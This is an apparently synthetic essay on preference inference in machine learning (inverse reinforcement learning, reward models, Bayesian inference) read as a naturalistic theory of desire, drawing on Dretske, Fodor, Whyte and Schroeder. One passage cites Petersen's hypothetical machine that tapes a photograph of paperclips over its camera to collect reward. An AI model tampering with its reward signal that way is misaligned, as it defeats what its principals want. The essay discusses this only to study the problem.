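# Preference inference in machine learning as a naturalistic theory of what people want

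## What does it mean to infer what someone wants?

Preference inference is the part of machine learning that works out what a person wants from what she does, chooses and says. Engineers need it because nobody knows how to write down everything that matters to the person a system serves (the *principal*) in a form that a computer can maximise. A household robot or a language model therefore gets its goal from behaviour. The principal, or someone standing in for her, supplies the behaviour, and an algorithm fits a numerical description of her wants to it.

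Philosophers of mind ask a related question about what makes some state of a person a desire for tea, rather than for coffee or for nothing in particular. Many of them want an answer in terms of causes, behaviour and biology that doesn't use the word "desire". Preference inference and this philosophical project both start from things an observer could in principle measure, and both need an assumption about how wants produce behaviour to get from those measurements to a claim about what somebody wants.

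The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) introduces its subject with Nora, who wants tea. She typically makes herself a cup, and if she can't have one yet, she feels the lack of it and her thoughts drift back to it. The same example can illustrate the machine-learning vocabulary. A *state* describes her situation at one moment, such as kettle empty, kettle boiled or tea in hand. An *action* is something she can do in a state. Her *policy* is the rule that gives her action, or the probability of each action, in every state. A *reward function* scores states, actions or outcomes. Preference inference methods use it to represent what she wants, for example by scoring tea in hand 1 and coffee 0. The mathematics doesn't require Nora to feel anything when the scores are high.

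Tea takes time to make, so the formalism must also specify how much a later reward counts relative to an immediate one. It does this with the *discount factor*, a number γ between 0 and 1. The value of a reward n steps away is multiplied by γⁿ. If γ is 0.9 and tea is two steps away, its score of 1 shrinks to 0.81, and Nora would choose an instant coffee that scores 0.85. An observer who ignored her impatience would conclude that she likes coffee more than tea.

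The *planner* turns a reward function into a policy, and it contains all of Nora's skill, bias and error. An observer sees, at best, the policy. To infer the reward function from the policy, he has to know the planner or assume one.

### Actions, comparisons and words

*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) takes observed actions and searches for a reward function that would explain them, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning takes a reward function and searches for a good policy. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the first algorithms for IRL in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They assumed the observed behaviour was optimal and still found a large set of reward functions that would explain it. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), computed a probability for each candidate reward function instead of choosing one. In one of their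 small examples, an expert keeps steering back to the same state. A high reward in that state would explain this, but so would a high reward in either of two other states that she sometimes reaches from it.

People can often recognise behaviour that they would struggle to demonstrate. Few could steer a simulated robot through a backflip joint by joint, for example, but most can tell which of two attempts looks more like one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and asked which they preferred. They then trained a network, called a *reward model*, to score behaviour so that people were more likely to prefer the clip with the higher total score. Teaching the backflip took about an hour of human time. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes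 how developers of language models use the same step. Raters compare two answers to one prompt, and the reward model estimates a hidden utility that would explain their choices.

Words can carry information that the action leaves out. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a user who tells a booking system "I'd like the JetBlue flight" when that flight is expensive. The booking alone would suggest that she likes expensive JetBlue flights. But she called it "the JetBlue flight" and not "the expensive flight", so the airline probably mattered to her, and she may still prefer cheap flights when all else is equal. The paper's model assumes that speakers choose words partly to get the right flight now and partly to reveal preferences that will help with later bookings. It then infers which preferences would have made those words likely.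 The approach comes from the Rational Speech Act framework, a computational model of language use. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) describes the framework's listener as reasoning about the process that generated an utterance, and *How to talk so AI will learn* (2022) uses that listener to infer the speaker's reward function by "inverting the speaker model".

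That phrase fits the other two methods as well. All of them are versions of one line of probability theory, Bayes' theorem:

P(want | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | want) × P(want)

The left side is how probable a particular want is once the observer has seen the behaviour. The first term on the right, the *likelihood*, is how probable the behaviour would be if the person had that want, and the observer uses the planner to calculate it. The last term, the *prior*, is how probable the want was before the observer saw the behaviour. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the observer multiplies the two terms for each candidate want and rescales the results to add up to one.

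*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) makes the shared structure explicit by treating every piece of behaviour as a choice from a set of options, with a rule that maps each option to robot behaviour. Demonstrations, comparisons and instructions all fit this description, and so does switching the robot off, since the person could have left it running.

Many working systems skip the full calculation. Christiano and colleagues look for a reward model that fits the comparisons well, without specifying a prior. But a method can still have an implicit prior when none is specified. Ramachandran and Amir prove that when the expert's policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the most probable reward function under a particular prior, in which most states are expected to carry little reward.

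The usual choice of likelihood is *Boltzmann rationality*, in which a person picks an option with probability proportional to exp(β × its value), where the value counts later rewards as well as immediate ones. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, explain that the person chooses at random when β is zero and always takes the best option in the limit as β goes to infinity. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula as the guess that assumes least about someone whose reward is, on average, within a fixed distance of the best available. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls Boltzmann rationality the standard model.

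### Three cups of tea

Suppose an observer watches Nora choose between tea and coffee on three mornings, and she pours tea each time. His two hypotheses are that she wants tea (tea scores 1, coffee 0) and that she wants coffee (coffee scores 1, tea 0). He starts by giving them equal probability and sets β to 1.

If Nora wants tea, the chance that she pours it on a given morning is e¹/(e¹ + e⁰), or about 0.73. If she wants coffee, the chance that she pours tea is about 0.27. With even priors, seeing her pour one cup of tea puts the probability of "wants tea" at 0.73. After three cups of tea, the observer cubes both numbers, getting roughly 0.39 and 0.02, and rescales them to sum to 1, which raises the probability to 0.95.

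Each cup of tea multiplies the odds in favour of "wants tea" by e^β, so three cups multiply them by e^(3β). This shortcut makes it easy to change one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | β | Prior for "wants tea" | After three cups of tea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Nora makes fewer slips | 2 | 0.5 | 0.998 |
| Nora tends to pick what she does not want | −1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
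| The observer starts out doubtful | 1 | 0.05 | 0.51 |

Nora did exactly the same thing in every row.

Some of these assumptions do more harm than others. Enough evidence corrects a doubtful prior, so the observer who started at 0.05 is above 0.99 after ten cups of tea. But if β has the wrong sign, more data makes him more confident in the wrong answer. With β at −1, he is almost certain after ten cups of tea that she wants coffee.

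A negative β lies outside the usual range, but some people behave a little as if they had one. In a case from Dennis Stampe, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a nervous tennis player believes that serving in a certain way will produce a double fault, and the belief disposes her to serve that way. She doesn't want to double fault, but anyone who inferred her wants from her serves using a positive β would conclude that she did. Behaviour alone doesn't determine the sign of β, since a Nora who wants coffee and has a β of −1 pours tea exactly as often as a Nora who wants tea and has a β of 1. Tan and colleagues cite a general result of this kind by Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), which shows that even a preference for simpler models of a person does not rule out the anti-rational reading.

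The table also holds some assumptions fixed. One is which options Nora had. If somebody had hidden the coffee, she would have poured tea whatever she wanted, and after three cups the observer's probability would still have been 0.5. Jeon and colleagues warn about this problem for demonstrations, where the person never sees a list of alternatives and the designer has to guess what the alternatives were. Another assumption concerns what Nora believes. de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, describes a shopper called Ben who picks up a can of anchovies. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think that the can contains it.

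### What a desire is about

The observer wrote down two hypotheses, named one of them "wants tea", and used arithmetic to choose between them. Nothing so far explains what would make that name correct, which is what philosophers want to know.

The *content* of a mental state is what the state is about. The content of a desire is whatever would satisfy it, and a *satisfaction condition* states what that is. For example, Nora's desire for tea is satisfied if and only if she gets tea. A person can feel satisfied without their desire being satisfied. If a friend hands Nora a convincing substitute and she never notices, she will be happy, but her desire for tea will still be unmet.

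A theory of content is *naturalistic* if it explains what gives mental states their content without using mental, semantic or evaluative terms. This standard is hard to meet. The more sophisticated of the action-based theories in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy holds that to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. This is close to a planner, since it states how a desire, given some beliefs, produces behaviour. It isn't naturalistic as it stands, because it uses the mental term "believes". A rival theory, on which to desire something is to believe that it is good, uses an evaluative term as well as a mental one. Ruth Millikan and David Papineau come closer by proposing that desires have the biological function of producing actions, provided that someone can explain "function" without appealing to minds or values.

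Bayes' theorem does not help here, because it only ranks hypotheses that a modeller has already written down and labelled. Suppose the tea always stands on the left. Then "wants whatever is in the left-hand pot" predicts the same three cups as "wants tea", and if the modeller lists both with equal priors, they end up equally probable. If the modeller had not thought of the left-hand pot, that hypothesis would have stayed at zero probability. Swapping the pots would separate these two hypotheses, but philosophers have a version that is harder to eliminate, the *disjunction problem* of explaining why Nora's desire is about tea, and not about "tea or whatever else she mistakes for tea".

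Few authors have connected this with machine learning, but Petersen (2020) does so explicitly in *Machines learning values*. He says one obstacle to building a machine that learns human values is the difficulty of telling the content of a system's values from its physical or computational structure. He links this to the debate over whether mental content can be "naturalized", which he defines as "shown to be a purely physical property (in some broad sense)". His example is a machine that gets its reward when its cameras register piles of paperclips. Its goal might be to make paperclips or just to receive pictures of them, and a machine with the second goal could tape a photograph over the lens. Petersen leans towards Daniel Dennett's view that content may be indeterminate in simple systems and becomes more definite as a system gains more ways of sensing and responding to its surroundings.

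Petersen's question, however, is about the machine's own values, and the principal appears mainly as the source it learns from. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also focuses on the machine. It compares reading beliefs and desires off an AI system with *radical interpretation*, a philosophical programme of the 1970s for working out a person's beliefs, desires and meanings from facts that mention none of them. In preference inference, the machine interprets a human being, but the problem of content remains. If it is unclear what makes the machine's goal about paperclips, it is just as unclear what makes Nora's desire about tea, and a system meant to serve her needs to get that right.

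Every method of this kind therefore raises two questions. What must it assume about a person's rationality, errors, beliefs and likely wants before it can use her behaviour to infer what she wants? And do those assumptions describe people, or set standards for them?

The second question is easy to miss because the same formula can serve as a finding or as a rule of interpretation. Tan and colleagues distinguish the thesis that people's behaviour roughly maximises the satisfaction of their preferences from the thesis that a rational agent ought to maximise expected utility. A positive β for Nora could rest on something like the first thesis, as a finding about how people pour drinks. Psychologists could then check it, and someone like the tennis player would count as evidence against it. Or it could be a rule of interpretation, by which the observer credits Nora with whichever wants make most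 of her choices sensible. Her choices could never refute such a rule, because the observer would use it to decide what she wanted.

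## How can a desire be about something, on a naturalistic account?

Most naturalistic theories of content started with belief and perception, where there is an obvious physical relation. Tea in front of Nora tends to cause her to believe that there is tea in front of her. A room's temperature similarly affects the height of the column in an alcohol thermometer. If the column is 3.5 centimetres high when the room is at 10°C, anyone who knows the height can work out the temperature, and the link would hold even if nobody ever read the thermometer. Informational theories try to explain content in terms of links like this.

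Fred Dretske's *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) contains the strictest version. As Ryder (2009), in *Problems of representation II*, explains, Dretske's condition is that a signal r carries the information that p only when

P(p | r) = 1

Real thermometers fail this test. If the glass has a small hole, some alcohol leaks out, and the column can stand at 3.5 centimetres when the room is at 12°C. So a height of 3.5 centimetres guarantees only that either the glass is intact and the room is at 10°C, or the glass has a hole of a certain size and the room is at 12°C, and so on for every other possible fault.

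The mental version of this is the disjunction problem, which Jerry Fodor put in its best-known form in 1984. Suppose the sight of tea causes 95 out of 100 occurrences of T, a state of Nora's brain, and the sight of a herbal infusion that looks just like tea causes the other five. P(tea | T) is then 0.95, so T does not carry the information that there is tea in front of her. P(tea or infusion | T) is 1, so T carries the information that there is tea or infusion. But if T is about tea or infusion, it is accurate when the infusion causes it, and Nora has made no mistake. If the threshold were lowered to 0.9, T would carry the information that there is tea, but it would still carry the information that there is tea or infusion. Ryder adds that no single threshold would suit every subject, because people judge some things, such as temperature, more reliably than others, such as anger. A theorist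 would therefore have to know what a state was about before choosing its threshold.

### Normal conditions

Dennis Stampe had suggested a repair in 1977. Twelve rings in a tree stump mean that the tree was twelve years old, but only if the weather was normal, since a tree may fail to grow a ring in a very bad year. Stampe called the circumstances in which the link holds "fidelity conditions". On this view, Nora's T is about whatever causes it under normal conditions, which exclude dim light, hallucinogens and herbal infusions in teacups. Dretske similarly related information to "channel conditions", such as the glass of the thermometer being intact.

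The theorist then has to specify which conditions are normal without using the content of the state. In Ryder's example, recognising a tuba takes good light, whereas recognising a star takes darkness. To pick the right light for a given brain state, the theorist must already know whether the state is about tubas or stars.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* collects further objections, several of them Fodor's. Even if the theorist finds conditions under which only tea causes T, T might be about tea in good light rather than tea in general. Or it might be about the image of tea on Nora's retina, which also causes T every time she sees tea, however normal the conditions are. And even if T is about tea when the light is good, the theorist must still explain why it is about tea when the light is bad, which is when she is most likely to make a mistake.

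In Fodor's own solution, *asymmetric dependence*, mistakes depend on the correct cases and not the other way round. He published it in 1987 and refined it in *A Theory of Content and Other Essays* (1990), and it doesn't mention normal conditions. The infusion causes T only because it looks like tea, and tea causes T. If tea stopped causing T, the infusion would stop as well. But if Nora learned to tell the two apart, the infusion would stop causing T while tea would still cause it. T is therefore about tea. Shojaeenejad (2017), in *Success Semantics*, objects that this dependence is at least as mysterious as content, and that philosophers assign it to fit their intuitions about what a state means. It does seem possible to describe Nora differently. Perhaps tea and the infusion both cause T because both are brown and steaming. Neither link would then depend on the other, and T would be about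 brown, steaming drinks.

### Wanting what is not there

None of this carries over easily to desire. Nora usually wants tea when she has none, so the probability that there is tea in front of her, given that she wants some, may be quite low. Her desire reliably goes with an empty cup, and perhaps a dry mouth. On Dretske's formula, the desire would carry the information that she lacks tea, which is roughly the opposite of what she wants. Other desires are for things in the distant future, such as the prosperity of one's descendants, which can't have caused anything yet.

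A causal theorist can reply that desires inherit their content from the mental representations they contain, which are something like words in the brain. Ryder notes that nearly all naturalists assume this about both beliefs and desires. If seeing tea normally causes a certain representation in Nora, the same representation could occur in her desire when there is no tea around. This may be right, but it relies on an empirical hypothesis about how the brain stores thoughts. It also leaves open what makes one state containing the representation a desire for tea and another a belief about it. And it doesn't help someone who can only watch Nora pour drinks to work out what she wants.

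The most widely held theory of desire defines a desire by what it makes a person do. In its simplest form, to desire p is to be disposed to act so as to bring p about. One objection, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that a woman who tends to stutter would then count as wanting to stutter. Many philosophers therefore prefer a version that includes beliefs, on which to desire p is to be disposed to act in ways one believes will bring p about. Stampe's counterexample to this version is a nervous tennis player who is disposed to do what he believes will make him double fault, even though he doesn't want to double fault.

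Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, recounts Warren Quinn's example of Radioman, who is disposed to turn on every radio he comes across but gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it. People are disposed to do some things they don't want to do and, as Saul Kripke stressed in discussing meaning, to make mistakes.

People also have desires that no action could serve. For example, someone may want a committee to decide in her favour regardless of what she does. A defender of the theory can call this a wish rather than a desire, or can say that she would still be disposed to act if she mistakenly thought that acting would help.

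Stampe's own view, published in 1987, was that to desire something is for it to appear good to you, in something like the way things appear in perception. A person can believe that an early night would be good without its seeming good to her, and Stampe would say that she doesn't want one. The theory gives the right answer about the tennis player, since nothing about a double fault appears good to him. But a naturalist would have to explain both "good" and "appears" before using it. It is also unclear how the theory applies to rats, which seem to want to get away from cats but probably do not represent anything as good.

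Theories based on evolutionary function, such as Millikan's and Papineau's, keep the link with action but replace dispositions with purposes. Producing double faults isn't the function of the tennis player's belief, so his serve doesn't reveal a desire for them. Function also defines error independently of how often it occurs. The usual objection is Swampman, an imaginary creature formed by chance as an exact physical copy of a human being. He has no history and so no evolved functions, but he would reach for the tea just as Nora does, and many philosophers think he would want it.

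### Beliefs and desires that define each other

Another problem with the tennis player's theory is that it explains desires in terms of beliefs. Robert Stalnaker accepted this and defined the two together in *Inquiry* (1984), in a passage that Stanley quotes in *"Assertion" and Intentionality*. A person desires p when she is inclined to behave in ways that would tend to lead to p if her beliefs were true. She believes p when she is inclined to behave in ways that would tend to get her what she desires if p and the rest of her beliefs were true.

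These definitions leave a lot of freedom in assigning beliefs and desires. Suppose Nora goes to the left-hand pot. She may want tea and believe the pot contains tea, or want coffee and believe it contains coffee. Each pair of desire and belief fits both definitions, and still does if the interpreter makes the same swap everywhere else. Interpretationists, who assign a person's beliefs and desires together to make sense of her, start with the same freedom.

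Stalnaker removed it by adding causes. On his account, Nora believes p only if she is in a state that, under optimal conditions, she would be in only if p were true, and because p was true. If conditions are optimal and the pot contains tea, her belief about the pot is a belief that it contains tea. Given that belief, the first definition implies that she wants tea. The theory therefore solves the problem of the absent object, because it requires only beliefs, not desires, to have their objects among their causes. But the theory now depends on "optimal conditions", which Stalnaker has to specify without mentioning what anyone believes or means. The objection about tubas and stars applies to his theory as much as to Dretske's.

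Stalnaker's contents are also coarse. He identifies a content with the set of possible situations in which it is true, so two descriptions that are true in exactly the same situations have the same content. Hesperus and Phosphorus are both names for Venus, so on this account nobody can believe that Hesperus is visible in the morning without believing the same of Phosphorus, though it seems that somebody could. The same should go for desires. A reward function that scores states of the world must likewise give the same score to seeing Hesperus and seeing Phosphorus, even if the person has asked to see only one of them.

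### Whyte's way out of the circle

Jamie Whyte's theory, *success semantics*, tries to explain what beliefs are about without relying on what causes them. It develops a remark that Frank Ramsey made in 1927 about a chicken that avoids a certain kind of caterpillar. Avoiding the caterpillars is useful to the chicken if and only if they are poisonous, so Ramsey suggested that one might call its behaviour a belief that they are poisonous. Nanay (2012), in *Success semantics*, quotes Whyte's general version from 1990, in which a belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that the actions it and any desire jointly cause will satisfy that desire.

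Actions usually depend on several beliefs at once, so Whyte has to separate their contributions. Nanay compares this to solving simultaneous equations. For example, the belief that the cookies are in the cupboard combines with different beliefs to cause different actions, and its content is the same contribution it makes to the success of each action.

A locked cupboard seems to be a counterexample to the claim that true beliefs guarantee success. All of a person's beliefs about the cookies may be true, and she may still not get them because she never thought about the lock. Whyte replied that she also believes, falsely, that nothing will get in her way. Nanay thinks this reply fails however Whyte defines the extra belief. If it is supposed to be a belief that people need in order to act, then Whyte is wrong, because people often try things that they are unsure will work. If it is defined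 as whatever belief would make success certain, the theory is true by definition and explains nothing. Shojaeenejad prefers to say that true beliefs raise the probability of success, which is a weaker but more plausible claim.

The larger difficulty is that Whyte's definitions of belief and desire are circular. His definition of belief mentions the satisfaction of desires, and he defines a desire's satisfaction condition as whatever is guaranteed to result from any action the desire causes, if the beliefs behind the action are true. Philosophers can often define several things together without vicious circularity by describing the pattern of causes they form, but Shojaeenejad points out that the pattern here is too simple. Two kinds of state combine to produce behaviour, and that behaviour gives one kind a certain property when the other kind has another property. This pattern doesn't settle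 which kind is belief and which is desire, or which property is truth and which is satisfaction.

Whyte's solution, published in 1991, was to find some *basic desires* whose content he could explain without mentioning beliefs. He began with Bertrand Russell's idea that a desire goes away when one gets what one wants. Wittgenstein had objected that a punch in the stomach can take away a hungry man's desire for food, even though he didn't want a punch. So Whyte added reinforcement. If Nora craves cherries, buys some at the market and eats them, the craving stops and she becomes more likely to go to the market the next time she has it. A punch might stop the craving too, but it wouldn't make her more likely to go back to whoever hit her. On Whyte's account, a basic desire is for whatever would make it go away in a way that reinforces the behaviour that led there. Once he has the content of some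 basic desires, he can use his definition of belief to get the content of the beliefs that work with them, and then use those beliefs to get the content of further desires.

Chandler (2006), in *Whyte on desire fulfilment conditions*, found a fault in this procedure. Suppose Nora believes there are cherries in the fridge. Whyte defines the content of that belief by what would satisfy *any* desire it works with, and so far only her craving for cherries has any content. If the belief works with no other desire, the procedure stops there. If it also works with her desire to bake a pie for a guest, Whyte needs the content of that desire to fix the content of the belief, but he was hoping to use the belief to fix the content of the desire.

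Chandler also doubts the definition of desire itself. If true beliefs are enough to ensure that an action brings about what a person wants, they are often enough to ensure many side effects she doesn't care about. Comparing different actions rules out some of these as things she wants. For example, Nora uses electricity when she makes tea at home, but not when she buys it in a café. But every cup of black tea contains caffeine, so the definition implies that she wants the caffeine too.

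### Real and imitation cherries

Whyte recognised that even basic desires caused trouble for his account. Suppose someone slips cherries into Nora's handbag and she never notices. If she wanted to have some cherries, her desire is now satisfied. But the desire doesn't go away, and she is no more likely to repeat anything she did. Now suppose a grocer sells her imitation cherries that she can't tell from real ones. She wants only real cherries, because she thinks they are healthier. Eating the imitations ends her craving, and she goes back to the same grocer next week. If reinforcement alone determines what she wanted, she wanted "cherries or imitation cherries", so the disjunction problem arises for desire too.

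Whyte appealed to normal conditions. It isn't normal to overlook cherries in one's bag or to mistake imitations for them, so these cases don't count towards content. He saw that he couldn't define normal conditions as those in which a desire goes away only when the person gets what she wants, because that would assume the content he was trying to explain. He also couldn't define them as the usual conditions, because mistakes would be usual if every grocer in town sold imitations. He proposed instead that a desire is for whatever would go on ending it, and reinforcing the behaviour, no matter how much the person's senses improved. With a sharper palate, Nora would notice the imitations and stop buying them, so they were never what she wanted.

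Anandi Hattiangadi objected in 2007 that nobody can decide what counts as an improvement in someone's perception without assuming what that person wants. Shojaeenejad thinks the account is less obviously circular, since an improvement could just be an ability to tell more things apart, which can be defined without reference to desires.

That answers the charge as Hattiangadi put it, but it leaves open which improvements matter. If Nora became able to detect microscopic differences between cherries and found some of them disgusting, it wouldn't follow that she had never wanted those cherries. An improvement can also change what she wants. She now likes cherries of any acidity, but a finer palate might make her fussy. Whyte needs to separate the improvements that would expose a mistake from those that are irrelevant or would give her a new desire, and it is hard to see how he could do that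 without knowing what she wants now. Hattiangadi's conclusion therefore seems right, though reaching it takes an extra step. Shojaeenejad adds a case that better senses wouldn't help with. If someone forces cherries into Nora's mouth and makes her chew and swallow, she has eaten cherries, but there is no behaviour of hers to reinforce.

Shojaeenejad proposes keeping reinforcement but changing which desires the account treats as basic. A desire for real cherries depends on Nora's beliefs, because whether it goes away depends on whether she *believes* she has eaten real cherries. But an inclination towards a cherry-like taste goes away when she has the taste, whatever she thinks she is eating, and an infant could have it without any beliefs about cherries. Shojaeenejad calls such states *immediate desires*, and they include inclinations towards other sensations and away from pain. Imitation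 cherries are not a counterexample to the reinforcement account of these desires, because they do provide the taste.

Beliefs and other desires get their content in levels. The lowest beliefs, such as the belief that a small red object will taste of cherry, get their content from the immediate desires they help to satisfy. The next desires get theirs from those beliefs, and so on upwards. This may also help with Chandler's objection, since the content of the lowest beliefs no longer depends on the content of every desire they might work with. But a belief that gets its content only from desires about taste can be no more precise than those desires require. At that level, nothing distinguishes "there are cherries in the fridge" from "there are things in the fridge that taste like cherries".

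The difference between real and imitation cherries must therefore enter at a higher level. To care about it, Nora must be able to represent that her experiences have causes, and that two different causes can produce the same taste. Nobody has yet fully explained how she comes to do this, which is the hardest part of the theory and the part that matters most to anyone who wants to serve her. A convincing substitute for tea would satisfy her inclination towards the taste but not her desire for tea, and a system that had learned only the inclination would score the two drinks the same.

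The foundations aren't completely secure either, because electrodes or drugs can stimulate the brain's reward system directly. If a pulse of current ended Nora's craving and reinforced whatever she had just done, the theory would seem to imply that her craving was for "a cherry-like taste or a pulse of current". Shojaeenejad might accept that, or might exclude the electrode as abnormal, but then the theory would again have to appeal to normal conditions.

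### Desire as what drives learning

Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988) also used reinforcement, but explained what a state represents by what had actually reinforced behaviour in the past. Whyte asked what *would* reinforce it, so his account allows Swampman to have desires from his first moment. Timothy Schroeder's *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) went further and identified desire with the learning mechanism. To desire p is to use representations of p to drive reward-based learning, which in humans is carried out by a brain circuit that releases dopamine. On this view, Radioman doesn't want to turn on radios, because being disposed to turn them on isn't enough to make doing so a reward. Somebody can also want a committee to decide in her favour whatever she does, because the learning signal doesn't require her to have influenced the decision.

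Schroeder's theory is about what makes a state a desire, and it relies on the phrase "representations of p" for what makes it a desire for *cherries*. When Nora eats an imitation, her brain represents it as a cherry, and that representation drives the learning. If the representation means "cherry", she wanted cherries and made a mistake, but if it means "cherry or imitation", she got what she wanted. The theory can't determine which is correct without an account of representation, such as Dretske's or Fodor's, and those accounts must first solve the disjunction problem.

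Pober raises a different question about the same circuit. The circuit tracks the reward a person is receiving and the reward she can expect a moment later, and it learns from surprises. In a 1992 experiment by Schultz and colleagues, monkeys got apple juice if they pressed the left-hand of two levers when a light blinked. At first, their dopamine neurons fired when the juice arrived. Once they had learned the task, the neurons fired at the light, and the juice produced no extra signal because the monkeys already expected it.

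Arpaly and Schroeder (2014) tie desire to the reward received. Pober illustrates what is odd about this with Homer, who loved a certain chocolate bar as a child. Homer buys one on a whim, his mouth waters as he unwraps it, and then he finds it far too sweet. If desire depends on the reward received, he didn't want the bar. Arpaly and Schroeder could say that he wanted a certain taste and wrongly believed the bar would provide it. Pober thinks it more natural to say that he wanted the bar and didn't enjoy it, and he identifies desires with the reward system's expectations of what will be rewarding. His main argument is that desires cause people to go and get things, so they have to be active before the thing arrives, and the signal for received reward comes too late. Arpaly and Schroeder had already rejected identifying desires with expectations, because an expectation can be true or false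 and a desire can't. Pober replies that desires may represent things too.

The disagreement affects what counts as good evidence of what Homer wanted. He bought the chocolate bar because he expected to like it, but his face after the first bite shows that he didn't. An algorithm that learned from his purchases would score the bar high, while one that learned from the ratings he gave afterwards would score it low. The purchases are the better evidence if Pober's theory is right, and the ratings are better if Arpaly and Schroeder's is.

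## What can inverse reinforcement learning recover if we know how the person plans?

An observer using inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) would see Homer buy the chocolate bar but would have no ratings. The observer would also need to know Homer's planner, which is how he turns rewards into behaviour. Nobody knows a real person's planner exactly, but we can start by assuming the observer does, because whatever IRL can't recover in that case it can't recover in harder cases either. Suppose the observer knows Nora's planner exactly, including her discount factor γ and her noise level β. He also knows where each action leads, and has watched her for so long that he knows how often she takes each action in every state.

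### Ng and Russell's inequality

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell assume that the person behaves optimally. In the simplest version, the reward also depends only on the state she is in. The value of a state is then its own reward plus γ times the value she can expect from the next state. Whatever Nora does in state s, she collects the same reward for being there, so her choice should depend only on where the actions lead. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives the resulting condition. Let V(s′) be the value of state s′ when Nora follows her usual policy, and let P(s′ | s, a) be the chance that action a takes her from s to s′. Her usual action a\* is optimal in s if and only if, for every other action a,

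Σ P(s′ | s, a\*) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

where both sums run over all possible next states. Each value V(s′) is a weighted sum of rewards, so this is a list of linear inequalities in the unknown rewards. A reward function explains Nora's behaviour if it satisfies all of them.

If every reward is zero, every value is zero, and each inequality becomes 0 ≥ 0. The all-zero reward is therefore consistent with any behaviour, since a person who wanted nothing would be acting optimally whatever they did.

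Excluding the all-zero reward doesn't help much. If Nora always makes tea, a reward of one millionth for tea and zero for everything else also explains her behaviour. If rewards can depend on actions as well as states, we can always explain what she does with a reward of 1 for doing what she usually does and 0 for anything else, which treats her as wanting to behave the way she already behaves.

Ng and Russell choose among the solutions by picking the reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from the alternatives. This rules out the trivial answers, but it tends to exaggerate differences in reward. Suppose scores must lie between 0 and 1, and Nora's true scores are 0.51 for tea and 0.50 for coffee. Because she is optimal, she always takes the tea, and the sharpest separation gives tea 1 and coffee 0.

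### Taxi drivers and noisy choices

People don't always take the best option, and this is useful for inferring what they want. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) studied the routes of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They described each route by 22 numbers, such as the miles of interstate and the number of hard left turns. They assumed that a route's reward was a weighted sum of these numbers, and set out to find the weights.

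Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already shown how a learner could come close to an expert's performance, as judged by the expert's own unknown reward, without ever recovering that reward. Their learner matches the expert's averages. If the expert's routes average two left turns and five miles of interstate, so do the learner's. But many different mixtures of routes have the same averages. Ziebart and colleagues choose the most spread-out mixture, the one with *maximum entropy*, because it adds no preference beyond what the averages require. In a road network, where each turn has a definite result, this gives

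P(route) ∝ exp(reward of the route)

which is Boltzmann rationality applied to whole routes. The all-zero reward is no longer a universal explanation, because it now predicts that drivers take every route equally often.

The data covered more than 100,000 miles of driving. Ziebart and colleagues trained the model on a fifth of the usable trips and tested it on the other 7,403. They gave the model the start and destination of each trip. On average, its most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72.4% for a model that always picked the fastest route. This is good evidence that the learned weights capture something about how these drivers choose roads. It is weaker evidence about what they want, because the model was given the destination, which is usually the main thing a driver wants from a trip.

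A competing model in the same test applies the Boltzmann formula at each junction instead of to whole routes. Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian IRL uses this planner. In this model, the value of an action is what the driver would get by taking it now and acting as well as possible afterward. The driver therefore makes mistakes but doesn't account for her future mistakes when she plans.

Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the difference with three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share the first stretch of road. The whole-route model gives each route a probability of one third. The junction model gives the separate route one half and the other two a quarter each, because the driver first chooses between two roads and chooses between the two overlapping routes only after taking the road they share.

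We can also use these models in reverse, to infer preferences from choices. If a driver takes all three routes equally often, the whole-route model implies that she likes them equally. But at the first junction she takes the road to the separate route only half as often as the other road, so the junction model, with β at 1, implies that the separate route is worse by ln 2, or about 0.69. In both models people usually choose better options, so an observer who knew only that about Nora wouldn't know which planner she uses.

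Bayesian IRL also needs a prior. Ramachandran and Amir suggested treating all rewards within fixed limits as equally probable. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, point out that this makes some behaviour more likely than other behaviour. In the example of the three routes, if each route's score is drawn at random from the same range, each has a one-in-three chance of being the best. Before seeing the driver move, the observer therefore gives her a two-in-three chance of taking the road that two of the routes share. Lazzati and Metelli consider this a bias and propose priors under which every deterministic policy is equally likely. Such priors usually don't treat all rewards as equally likely, and it doesn't seem unreasonable to expect people to head towards the place with more options.

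Some psychologists think that people read one another's goals in roughly this way. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, in *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009), showed people animations of a simple figure moving around obstacles towards one of several possible goals. People's judgements about the goal closely matched the output of a Bayesian model that inverts a planner. This supports inverse planning as an account of how people attribute goals, but it can't show that the attributions are right, because an animated figure doesn't have a goal.

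### Three reasons to walk down a corridor

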